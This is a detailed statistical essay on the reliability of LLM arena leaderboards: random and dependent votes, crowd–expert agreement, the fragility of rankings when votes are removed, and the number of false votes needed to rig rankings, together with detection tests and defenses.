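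LMArena's leaderboard counts every vote, but its analysis of prompt topics and languages counted only the first vote of each conversation, so that long conversations wouldn't dominate the results.

Including votes from later rounds of a conversation lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini models did better in these rounds when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model, so the result of one vote can affect which model is likely to win the next. Grouping votes by conversation would widen the intervals to reflect this dependence, but it wouldn't remove a systematic advantage for models that are good at continuing from other models' answers.

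### Overdispersion in Arena votes

If votes are independent and the scores are right, the number of wins in each pair should vary around its predicted value like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Dependence between votes should make it vary more, which is called overdispersion. Bakshi and colleagues measured overdispersion with Pearson's chi-squared statistic per degree of freedom, which should be about 1 when there is none. It was 1.71 in the 2024 log and 1.13 in the 2025 release.

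If dependence caused all of the excess, the 2024 intervals would need to be 31% wider (a factor of √1.71) and the 2025 intervals 6% wider. But the statistic also rises when the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the wrong win rates, and this effect grows with the number of votes per pair. The 2024 analysis had about 430 decisive votes per pair, and the 2025 analysis had about 90. If predictions were typically wrong by 2 percentage points, independent votes would produce values of about 1.69 for 2024 and 1.14 for 2025.

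Misfit alone could therefore explain both figures, but the votes may still have been dependent. The sandwich estimate already allows for misfit, so widening Arena's intervals by 31% would be right only if the excess came from dependence. The statistic can also miss some dependence because it compares votes within each pair. For example, someone who always favors model A may vote on A against B, then A against C, and never see the same pair twice.

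### What random votes cost

Suppose a share r of votes are coin flips and the rest favor model A with a probability of ½ + δ. A's overall win rate is then

(1 − r)(½ + δ) + r/2 = ½ + (1 − r)δ.

The margin shrinks to 1 − r times its true size. The number of votes needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r)². The table shows the effect for a true gap of 10 points in a head-to-head test with 90% power.

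| Share of random votes | Observed gap in points | Decisive votes needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 12,700 | |
| 10% | 9 | 15,700 | 23% |
| 20% | 8 | 19,800 | 56% |
| 30% | 7 | 25,900 | 104% |
| 50% | 5 | 50,800 | 300% |

The costs of random and dependent votes multiply. With 20% random votes and a design effect of 1.17, the test needs about 23,200 votes.

Random votes pull the scores together but, unlike dependent votes, leave the intervals almost unchanged. With 20% random votes, a true gap of 100 points appears as 79, and a gap of 400 points as 272. A reader who sees two close scores with narrow intervals can't tell whether the models are similar or many voters weren't paying attention.

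Votes cast at random don't favor any model, and neither does always clicking on the left if the platform places the models at random. Other careless habits cause bias. For example, voters who pick the longer answer without reading it favor models that write at length, and collecting more such votes narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias.

### An experiment with apathetic voters

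Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced some votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones and recorded the ranks of three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

When 10% of the votes were random, one model rose five places and another fell five. Llama 2 13B first fell and then rose. Chance would produce such shifts among models with nearly equal scores, since random votes pull all the scores together without favoring any model. The dataset had only about 1,800 votes per model, so the original ranks in the middle of the board were already uncertain. The experiment shows how fragile those ranks were, but it doesn't show that apathetic voters push particular models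 up or down.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate the real share of apathetic voters, and they explain that such votes are hard to filter out because careful raters also disagree with each other. Four computer science students, with clear instructions and unlimited time, rated answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and writing style. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A platform that discarded votes for disagreeing with the majority would therefore discard many careful ones.

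Zhao and colleagues call careful but unpredictable votes "arbitrary" and argue that they aren't noise. If people can't agree which of two answers is better, the models may be about equally good for that prompt. To find apathetic voters, the researchers suggest comparing voters' full rankings of the models, since people who disagree about single answers often agree more about which models are better overall.

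### How well the crowd agrees with experts

The main check of Arena's vote quality dates from 2024. Chiang and colleagues asked experts, all Berkeley graduate students, to rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

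The crowd agreed with individual experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79.4% and 89.8%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because every judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo most of the time. If two people each picked it in 85% of battles without looking at the answers, they would agree 74.5% of the time. The table compares the reported agreement with the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge preferred GPT-4-Turbo, assuming that the published win rates contain no ties.

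| Judges | Against Llama 2 13B: actual | Expected by chance | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo: actual | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

The crowd's agreement with experts was between 2 points below chance and 12 points above it. Each percentage has a margin of error of 5 to 7 points, or up to 10 if the 160 battles were split between the two pairs of models. The study is therefore weak evidence that individual votes match expert judgment, but it does support the ranking, because the crowd and the experts clearly preferred the same model in both pairs.

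The win rates also allow a rough estimate of how many votes were random. Against Llama 2 13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the crowd's votes and an average of 88.2% of the experts'. If random voting alone caused the difference, it made up about 18% of the crowd's votes. The same calculation for the battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo gives 27%. With so few battles, the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly half. Part of the difference must also come from factual errors that an attentive voter wouldn't notice without looking them up.

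Newer checks outside Arena are even smaller. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that turn videos into interactive worlds, three people judged each of 81 comparisons, and all three agreed on the direction in 31. Raters also saw one earlier comparison again without warning, at least eight questions later, and gave the same answer in 8 of 12 cases. The true consistency rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 86%. The task is also very different from choosing between two chat answers, so the result can't replace a new test on Arena.

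### Estimating each voter's reliability

Instead of discarding careless votes, a platform can give them less influence. Liu and colleagues add a sensitivity θ for each voter to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that A wins = θ × (a − b).

A voter with a large sensitivity θ reliably picks the higher-scoring model. A voter with a θ of zero votes at random, and one with a negative θ tends to pick the lower-scoring model. The software estimates the sensitivities and the scores together from the same votes.

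To estimate θ, the platform needs many votes from each person, preferably on models that differ clearly in strength. If an ordinary voter has θ = 1 and the models are typically g apart in log-odds, the standard error of θ after n votes is about 2/(g√n). With 100 votes on models 100 points apart, the standard error is 0.35, which is just enough to distinguish most ordinary voters from coin flippers. With 2.7 votes on the same models, it is 2.1, which makes the estimate useless. If the models are only 10 points apart, the standard error is 3.5 even with 100 votes.

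Liu and colleagues therefore kept only the 42 voters with at least 50 votes, which removed 87% of the data. On new votes, the method improved the AUC, a measure of how well predictions separate wins from losses, from 0.750 to 0.758. This gain is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in each figure, which was about 0.007.

The method did much better when the researchers corrupted the votes of up to half the voters. It identified the corrupted voters with an F1-score of about 90%, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. But the researchers' "random" voters never kept their original choice. A win for A always became a tie or a win for B, so these voters were systematically wrong, which makes them easier to detect than people who vote at random.

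*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for language models that act as judges. In its simulations, ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals contained the true scores less often as votes accumulated, while the new method's intervals kept their 95% coverage. The simulated judges differed in sensitivity, so the ordinary fit converged on scores that differed from those the researchers had set as true. Arena's intervals are meant to cover the best-fitting scores for its voters, and this result doesn't show that they fail to do so.

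Xu and colleagues also had ten language models judge answers from an early Arena dataset. Weighting the judges by sensitivity raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996 and reduced the average interval width by 5%. But it also compressed the scores by about a third, so the intervals became about 40% wider relative to the spread of the scores. The narrower intervals therefore don't mean that the method separates models better.

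A voter with a low θ isn't necessarily careless, because θ measures how well a voter follows the common ranking. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with one coding expert and two general judges. The expert prefers a terse, correct answer, while the other two prefer a polished answer with a fatal bug. Pooling their votes gives the correct answer only a 31% chance of winning. No set of positive sensitivities can represent the expert's opposite preference.

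Yu and colleagues add separate terms for such disagreements. On an Arena dataset judged by language models, their method predicted 65% of new judgments correctly, compared with 58% for both ordinary Bradley-Terry and the version with sensitivities alone. However, the main version of their theory requires each judge's own comparisons to connect all the models. On a leaderboard of 427 models, that takes at least 426 comparisons per judge.

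### Data that would settle the size of the error

Bakshi and colleagues could resample voters in the public 2024 log, but the public 2025 release identifies conversations and not voters, so nobody can tell whether two conversations came from the same person. Moondra and colleagues had to treat each vote in their Arena data as if it came from a different user. Arena promised in its April 2026 policy that anyone can audit the leaderboard using public data, but auditing voter dependence requires an anonymous code for each voter.

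With such codes, researchers could calculate each interval twice, once by vote and once by voter, and compare the widths. They can already do this for the models in the 2024 log. Arena could also publish both widths for its current board without releasing information about individual voters.

Measuring carelessness takes repeat votes, and Arena's data contain hardly any because its prompts are almost never reused across pairs, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes. If a share r of votes are coin flips and all other votes are fully consistent, a person who sees the same two answers twice will choose the same one with a probability of

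½ + ½(1 − r)².

Showing people the same pair of answers twice would give an estimate of r, the share of votes that are random. If 20% of votes are random and the rest are consistent, a person's two votes would match 82% of the time. About 2,300 repeat votes would be enough to estimate r to within 2 percentage points. In November 2026 Arena was collecting about 50,000 votes every four days, so this would take less than five hours of voting. Some inconsistent votes would come from people who find the answers equally good, so the test should include pairs with a clear difference in quality. Showing the same answers to other people as well would help separate carelessness from taste, since differences in taste lower agreement between people without making anyone less consistent.

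## What it means that removing a few votes can change the leader

If heavy or careless voters cast some of the votes, it matters how much a ranking depends on any small group of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. In the public Arena dataset of 57,477 votes and 64 models, removing two well-chosen votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed the top model. Two votes were enough mostly because the lead was so small, so the result is not strong evidence that the confidence intervals missed a serious weakness.

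### Finding the votes that matter most

There are 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from 57,477. At one second per fit, trying them all would take 52 years. Huang and colleagues therefore use an approximation that Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed for studies in economics in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020).

The method starts with an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit in which every vote has a weight of 1. Removing a vote means lowering its weight to 0. Instead of refitting the scores for each vote, the software calculates how fast the gap between two models changes as that vote's weight falls. This rate is the vote's influence. For one model whose opponents' scores are already known, removing a vote changes the score by about

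(p − y) / Σp(1 − p),

where y is the result and p the predicted probability of a win, as in the sandwich formula. Removing a loss (y = 0) raises the score. The numerator is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.9 for a loss to an opponent that the model should beat nine times out of ten, so upsets have the most influence.

The software then sorts the votes by influence, removes those that do most to keep the two models in their current order, and fits the scores again. The researchers report a reversal only if the new scores show one. The search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order, because several votes may have a larger effect together than their separate influences suggest. The reported counts are therefore upper limits on the number of removals needed.

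In the Arena dataset, both removed votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The paper is inconsistent about which model led before the removal. But removing a model's losses can only raise its score, so GPT-4-1106-preview must have led before GPT-4-0125-preview overtook it.

Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which preferred GPT-4's answer each time, and they suggest that the two votes were outliers. They may be right, but the method is designed to favor surprising results. A model that beats a weak opponent 95% of the time still loses one battle in twenty, and those losses belong in the data. Removing only the upsets that hurt one model would bias its score upwards.

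### Results in nine datasets

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test on seven of the nine datasets. They also measured the effect of removing whole models and counted how many votes would have to be reversed, swapping the winner and loser of each. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the leader.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Share of data | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals |
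|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,800 | 28 | 0.09% | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | | |
| MT-Bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | | |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 6 | 3 |
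| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 | 46 |

Huang and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and AI judges in how easily removing votes changed the rankings. On Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 2 removals with human votes and 9 with AI votes, but changing the top three took 29 with human votes and 24 with AI votes. Removing a single human vote was enough to swap the models in tenth and eleventh place.

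### Why the two papers' counts differ

The two papers agree on three datasets and differ on four. One reason they differ is that they treat ties differently. Huang and colleagues' main model includes only wins and losses, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. In a contest between two models, this wouldn't matter, because the number of removals is the winner's lead in votes. With many opponents, the two rules produce slightly different scores, and when the leaders are almost level, that can change the number of removals from 2 to 5.

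Ties can't explain the basketball figures, because NBA games always have a winner. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also use a refined influence estimate that accounts for the information lost when each vote is removed, but this should hardly change which games the method selects when each team has played thousands. If both papers fitted the same 109,892 games in the same way, 24 was not the minimum, because 17 removals were enough.

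The influence formula printed by Huang and colleagues contains an extra factor of p(1 − p), which would give a loss by a 90% favorite less influence than a loss in an even match. The extra factor is probably a misprint, since their method did select big upsets.

The WebDev figure of 179 is harder to believe. Reversing a loss removes it and adds a win, so in an even match one reversal has the same effect as two removals. Twelve reversals should therefore correspond to about 24 removals. Huang and colleagues needed only 18, so the search that returned 179 probably missed a much smaller set.

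### The link to the standard error

Suppose models A and B are compared in 1,000 decisive votes and A leads by 10 Arena points. A wins about 514 votes and B wins about 486. Removing 29 of A's wins, or 2.9% of the votes, would put B ahead.

The same reasoning works for a model with n votes against opponents of similar strength whose scores are well known. The sum Σp(1 − p) is then n/4, so removing one loss raises the score by 0.5/(n/4) = 2/n in log-odds. The standard error of the score is 2/√n. Moving the score by z standard errors therefore takes

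(2z/√n) / (2/n) = z√n removals.

The votes to remove are a share z/√n of the model's votes. The gap is 2z/√n in log-odds, so **the share of votes to remove is half the gap in log-odds**. A 10-point gap is 0.058 in log-odds, so the share is 2.9%, as in the example.

| Lead in Arena points | Model's votes | Lead in standard errors | Removals needed | Share of model's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 29 | 2.9% |
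| 10 | 27,000 | 4.7 | 780 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 29 | 28,800 | 2.9% |
| 4.1 | 27,000 | 1.96 | 320 | 1.2% |

The last row shows a lead that is barely statistically significant. Removing 1.2% of the model's votes would erase the lead, even though the interval is correct and no vote is faulty.

The first three rows illustrate the main result of Broderick and colleagues. More votes make a 10-point lead more certain, but they don't change the share of votes that someone would have to remove to erase it. According to their general condition, removing a share α of the data can overturn a conclusion if

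signal / noise ≤ shape.

The signal is the change needed to overturn the conclusion, which here is the gap in log-odds. The noise is the standard error times √n, and it equals 2 for even matches. The shape is the fraction of the total influence that comes from the most influential share α of the data. In even matches, every vote has equal influence, so the shape is α and the condition becomes the rule above.

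The √n also appears in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), a theoretical study of least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Azar, Feldman and Nadler prove that the estimate keeps its usual accuracy if the number of removals is well below √n, ignoring a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the number of variables. Removing a fixed share of the data can move the estimate by much more. In the voting example, √n removals move the score by exactly one standard error.

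Azar and colleagues trace the extreme fragility of some economic datasets to correlated observations or to a few enormous values. In a study of small loans in Mexico, for example, Broderick and colleagues reversed the sign of the estimated effect on profits by removing one of 16,500 households. A vote can't be an outlier of that kind, because in a plain fit even the most surprising loss has at most twice the influence of a loss to an equal opponent. But votes can be correlated if the same people cast many of them.

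### A tiny lead, and a misleading percentage

The lead in the Arena dataset was so small that removing votes at random sometimes changed the leader. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials, each removing a random 1% of the votes, and the Arena leader kept first place in 77 of them. On the other eight datasets, the leader kept first place in every trial. When they removed only 0.1% of the Arena votes, the leader kept first place 97% of the time.

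Removing a random share f of the votes typically moves a gap by about √f standard errors, which is a tenth of a standard error for 1%. The leader stayed first in 77% of such removals, which implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors. If GPT-4-0125-preview had the dataset's average of 1,800 votes, the formula gives 0.07 × √1,800, so removing about three ordinary votes would erase that lead. Removing two big upsets has about the same effect. The finding that two votes decide first place therefore shows little more than that the top two models were practically tied, which their scores and margins would also show.

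The figure of 0.003% makes the result sound more alarming because it divides by all the votes in the dataset, including those on models far down the board. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led by 4 points with 4,273 votes. By the formula, removing about 50 of its wins would erase that lead, or 0.0005% of the roughly 9.2 million votes on the board. The significant lead in the last row of the table above would take about 320 removals, which is 0.0035% of the same board. **The same percentage can therefore describe a near tie or a statistically significant lead.**

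Dividing the number of removals by √n gives a fairer comparison. The next table does this with the counts from Huang and colleagues, assuming that the leading contestants had an average number of votes or games. Uneven matches and uneven vote counts could make these figures off by a factor of about two.

| Dataset | Average votes or games per contestant | Removals | Approximate lead in standard errors |
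|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 1,800 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 1,560 | 9 | 0.2 |
| NBA basketball | 4,400 | 17 | 0.3 |
| Men's tennis | 56 | 6 | 0.8 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 1,120 | 92 | 2.8 |

The tennis leader was less than one standard error ahead, even though changing the leader required removing a larger percentage of the data than in any other case except MT-Bench with human votes. The percentage is high because 6 matches are a large share of 278. On Chatbot Arena, the leads under human and AI judges were both far too small to be significant, so the difference between 2 and 9 removals doesn't show which kind of judge is more reliable.

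### Why MT-Bench is sturdier

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it used expert judges and 80 questions designed to separate models. A simpler explanation is that its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were further apart. If votes were spread evenly among the six models, having to remove 92 votes to change the leader corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 to 50 points, depending on whether the removed votes were direct comparisons between the top two. In the Arena dataset, the gap between the top two was probably less than one point.

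The researchers' results support this explanation. When they deleted every battle involving the second-ranked Arena model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of 2. When they deleted every battle involving the second- through fifth-ranked models, it required removing 63. The remaining voters and prompts were of the same kind, but the leader's closest rivals were gone.

MT-Bench's ranking is also easier to change where its models are closer. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed to remove only 13 votes to swap its second and third models, compared with 92 for the first and second. When AI judges replaced the experts on MT-Bench, the leader still kept first place after the removal of more than 1% of the votes, unlike the leader of any crowdsourced dataset.

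Expert voters and better questions may still help. Fewer careless votes would widen the gaps between models, but probably not from less than one point to 25. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask experts and ordinary visitors to judge the same pairs of models on the same prompts.

### Requiring the intervals to separate

Both papers also tested whether rankings based on confidence intervals are harder to change. Huang and colleagues used the platform's old rule, under which every model whose interval overlapped the leader's could share first place. Removing 29 of the 57,477 Arena votes changed which models shared it. They take this as evidence that the fragility doesn't come from ignoring uncertainty.

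But this rule also has a sharp threshold. If the top of a model's interval is just below the bottom of the leader's, a small change makes them overlap, and the model joins the leader in first place. The 29 removals show that a model was close to that threshold, not that removing 29 votes could make a clearly worse model look significantly better.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake its neighbor by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. They applied it at one chosen position in each ranking and report that passing it took about 13 times as many actions on average as simply changing the order. That average matches their counts for reversals. For removals, the ratio ranged from about 5 on MT-Bench (62 against 13) to 114 on WebDev Arena (342 against 3). In the tennis data, no set of removals within the 5% limit passed the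 test.

For the Arena dataset, they report that removing 2 votes swapped the 22nd and 23rd models, and removing 19 separated them in reverse order. The figure of 19 looks too low. If each model had 1,800 votes, the gap would have to move by about 32 points, the sum of the two margins. That would take about 170 ordinary removals, or about 80 if every removed vote had the most influence possible.

The two models could have had unusually few votes, but the researchers' selection rule favors pairs with narrow intervals. Another possible cause is that their data contain every vote twice, once from each model's side. Unless the calculation corrects for this, the duplication makes the intervals 29% too narrow, though that alone wouldn't bring the number down to 19.

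### Slightly different voters

Arena is unlikely to lose exactly the two votes that matter most, but Broderick and colleagues care about such worst cases because the people in a study always differ somewhat from the people its results will affect. Some data are also missing for non-random reasons, and the world changes between the study and the decision. A conclusion that depends on a small part of the sample may not hold for a slightly different population.

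Broderick, also the senior author of the Arena study, applied this to language models in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. If first place depends on two or three votes out of tens of thousands, she said, users can't assume that the top model will consistently do better in practice. This is good advice, but it would also apply to a much sturdier lead, because a model that leads by 100 points still loses 36% of its comparisons with the runner-up.

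By this formula, a platform would have to lose 2.9% of the votes between two models to erase a 10-point lead, if every lost vote was a win for the leader. Real groups of voters are rarely unanimous. If the missing voters preferred the leader 75% of the time, the platform would have to lose 5.8% of the votes, and if they preferred it 60% of the time, 14%.

In July 2025, for example, Arena was discarding just under 4% of votes because users had asked the models for their names. Discarding 4% of votes would erase a 10-point lead only if about 86% of those votes were wins for the leader. That seems unlikely unless users mainly ask for names when they already like the answers. A 1-point lead would disappear if only 54% of the discarded votes were wins for the leader, which could easily happen.

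A confidence interval doesn't account for a change in who votes, so considering the effect of removing votes provides additional information. But when all votes have similar influence, the size of the gap between the top two models is enough to estimate that effect, without searching for individual votes.

The search would be more useful on Arena's live board, where inverse weighting gives votes on rarely shown pairs extra influence. Suppose a model has 9,000 votes against one equal opponent and 1,000 against another, and the two pairings are weighted equally. Each vote in the rare pairing then has five times the influence it would have without weighting, so removing about 58 votes could erase a 10-point lead, instead of 288. Neither paper tested this, because both used fits without inverse weighting. Arena could run the search on its own weighted votes and publish, for each leading model,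 the share of its votes that would have to be removed before it lost its place.

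## How many false votes change a ranking

A developer who wants a higher rank, or a gambler who has bet on one, could try to change the leaderboard with false votes. In January 2025, two teams estimated how many this would take, each working offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. The number depends mostly on how close the models are and how many votes they already have.

### Why confidence intervals give no protection

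A confidence interval accounts for random disagreement among honest voters. False votes all shift the score in the same direction, and the interval shifts with it.

A model with 10,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents has a 95% confidence interval of ±6.8 points. If someone adds 196 false wins, its score rises by about 6.8 points. The chance that the interval contains the true score falls from 95% to 50%, and the interval narrows slightly because of the extra votes.

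With 100,000 honest votes, about 620 false ones have the same effect. Although this is more false votes, their share is smaller, at 0.6% instead of 2%. If the share stayed at 2%, the interval would almost never contain the true score.

### The arithmetic of added votes

Adding a false win has about the same effect as removing a loss, so the arithmetic for removed votes carries over. To raise a model with n decisive votes against equal opponents by d points, someone has to add about

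n/2 × (10^(d/400) − 1) false wins.

| Gap in points | 4,000 honest votes | 20,000 honest votes | 60,000 honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 290 | 880 |
| 10 | 120 | 590 | 1,800 |
| 20 | 240 | 1,200 | 3,700 |
| 50 | 670 | 3,300 | 10,000 |

The number of false votes needed to close a given gap grows in proportion to the number of votes the targeted model already has. The millions of votes on other models make little difference. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points. Closing the gap would have taken about 50 false losses for Carbon or 240 false wins for Argon, which had five times as many votes.

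The number of false votes needed to change a ranking also depends on how evenly the models are matched. If a model beats its opponents three times out of four, a false loss moves its score three times as far as a false win.

### Voting only when the target appears

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who votes only in battles that seem to include a chosen model. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied removed votes.) They assumed the attacker recognizes the model correctly 95% of the time, and they refitted the scores after every 1,000 battles.

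The table shows how many false votes swapped neighboring models at the top of that leaderboard. The gaps in brackets are what the formula above would give for those counts.

| Places swapped | Votes for the lower model | Votes against the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 696 (12 points) | 557 (13 points) |
| Second and third | 903 (4 points) | 454 (8 points) |
| Third and fourth | 1,236 (21 points) | 3,125 (14 points) |
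| Fourth and fifth | 322 (2 points) | 163 (3 points) |

The two gaps in each row should be equal. They agree to within a factor of two, although the formula ignores uneven matches. The swap that took only 163 votes was between two models about one standard error apart. Two of these eight moves took more than 1,000 votes, although Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer.

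Models near the bottom needed fewer false votes because they had fewer existing votes. Llama 13B rose four places from last with 381 false votes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 3,127 to rise from fifth to first. Relative to its existing votes, however, Llama needed more false votes than Claude (16% compared with 7%).

An attacker must go through many battles to cast each of these votes, because each model appears in only about one battle in 65 when the platform draws evenly from 129 models. Bringing Claude to first place therefore took 206,000 battles, about as many as Arena's voters decided in 16 days in November 2026. A new model is easier to move if the platform shows it more often while it still has few votes.

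The vote counts may be too low. If the attacker also wrongly recognized the model in 5% of the other battles, they would cast about three mistaken votes for every correct one. The published counts roughly equal the number of battles in which the model would have appeared, so they seem to leave out the mistaken votes.

### How votes between other models move the target

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attacker who votes in every battle, including those without the target model. Those votes can still raise the target's rank, because rank also depends on other models' scores. If a rival 4 points above the target has 3,000 votes, about 35 false losses to other models will bring it level with the target, whose own score barely changes.

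Votes between other models can also shift the target's score a little. If 5% of the target's battles were against model A, and false wins over other models raise A's score by 10 points, the target's score rises by about half a point because its results against A now count as results against a stronger opponent. Min and colleagues give an informal proof that votes between other models can affect the target's score once there are enough votes, but the proof doesn't cover the size of the effect.

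The researchers simulated promoting six models with an average rank of 92. Voting only when the target model appeared raised these models an average of one place after 5,000 new battles and five places after 20,000. Voting in every battle raised them five places after 5,000 battles and ten after 20,000. When the researchers kept the target out of all 20,000 new battles, it still rose five or six places, so votes between other models can account for about half of the ten-place gain.

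Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, including those in which the attacker abstains, so their vote counts are comparable to the battle counts in the other study. In their abstract, they claim better ranks from "only hundreds of new votes", but the smallest number of votes for which they report average gains is 5,000.

Leading models were much harder to move. In a second group of 22 models, which included many leaders, voting in each of 20,000 battles raised a model by an average of two places. GPT-4o mini stayed fourth under every strategy, which is consistent with the gap of 14 to 21 points above it.

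Honest votes cast at the same time as the false ones gave little protection. Adding 100,000 of them reduced the average gain by at most two places, because they increased the total number of votes by less than 7%. Halving the shift in a model's score would take as many new honest votes as the model already had.

### Steering a model across a boundary

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found a more efficient way to choose the false votes. They tried to move a model into or out of the top k places by swapping it with its neighbor. After each vote, their method recalculated the gap between the two models and picked the result that would change the gap most. The method needed about 74 votes on average across seven datasets, compared with 92 for the method of Min and colleagues.

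These counts are much lower than the earlier ones because the models were next to each other in the ranking, most of the datasets were far smaller, and the simulated attacker knew which models were competing. Each run ended after 120 battles, so the averages may understate how many votes the harder swaps need.

The researchers also counted how many added votes would change first place if the attacker could pick both the pair and the winner. In the Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, nine were enough, but its top two models were practically tied. In three other datasets, they found no way to change the leader by adding up to 5% more votes. Those rankings may still be vulnerable. In Vision Arena, reversing 25 votes changed the leader, which should be equivalent to adding about 50, far below the limit of almost 1,500. The search could probably add each pairing only once, which may be why it found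 no solution.

### The 2024 test for anomalous users

Chiang and colleagues proposed a test that compares a user's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. Suppose model B, listed second in its pair, won 9 of 99 earlier votes against model A. A new vote for B has a p-value of (9 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.10. The test adds up −2 ln p over the user's votes and flags the user if, at any of five randomly chosen moments, the total exceeds the threshold for that number of votes. Ten votes with a p-value of 0.10 give a total of 46, above the threshold of 35.

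The researchers tried it on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 who seemed normal.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The test therefore caught 52% of the anomalous users, with a confidence interval of about 34% to 70%. Chiang and colleagues report a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure is close to the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14).

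That share would be much lower on a site where few users cheat. If 100 of 10,000 users were cheating and the error rates stayed the same, the test would flag 52 cheats and 396 honest people.

The test is also weakest when two models are closely ranked. If they are evenly matched, a vote for the one listed second has a p-value of about 0.5 and adds only 1.4 to the total, while the threshold rises by at least 2 per vote. A vote for the one listed first always has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing. Someone could therefore favor the same model every time without being flagged. None of the 25 anomalous users appeared to be promoting a model, so the experiment does not measure the test's error rate for people who are.

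### Newer tests and filters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a user's choices fit the usual distribution, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The test detected attackers who voted at random when their target was absent but failed to detect those who voted in line with the public ranking. The researchers then added random noise to the published scores so that anyone copying them would stand out. Adding more noise made it possible to detect more attackers but made the published leaderboard less accurate.

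Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for any model whose expected chance of winning was below 30%. This reduced the gain from voting in every battle from about ten places to six or seven. But the filter would also discard every honest vote for the weaker of two models more than 147 points apart, so the stronger model would appear to win every time. Among the top 49 models in November, which were much closer together, it would remove no votes.

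### Making false votes expensive

Without defenses, Huang, Nasr and colleagues put the cost of an attack at about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognize the target. Defenses add two further costs:

total cost = number of accounts × cost per account + number of battles × cost per battle + $440.

Requiring a login raises an attacker's cost per account, and a rate limit raises the number of accounts the attacker needs. CAPTCHAs and rejecting repeated prompts both raise the cost per battle. The researchers estimate that each new prompt would cost an attacker about $2.20. The table applies that figure to their simulated attacks and assumes, for illustration, a limit of 100 battles per account.

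| Simulated change | Battles | Accounts | Cost of new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to fourth | 18,000 | 180 | $40,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to first | 45,000 | 450 | $99,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first | 206,000 | 2,060 | $453,000 |

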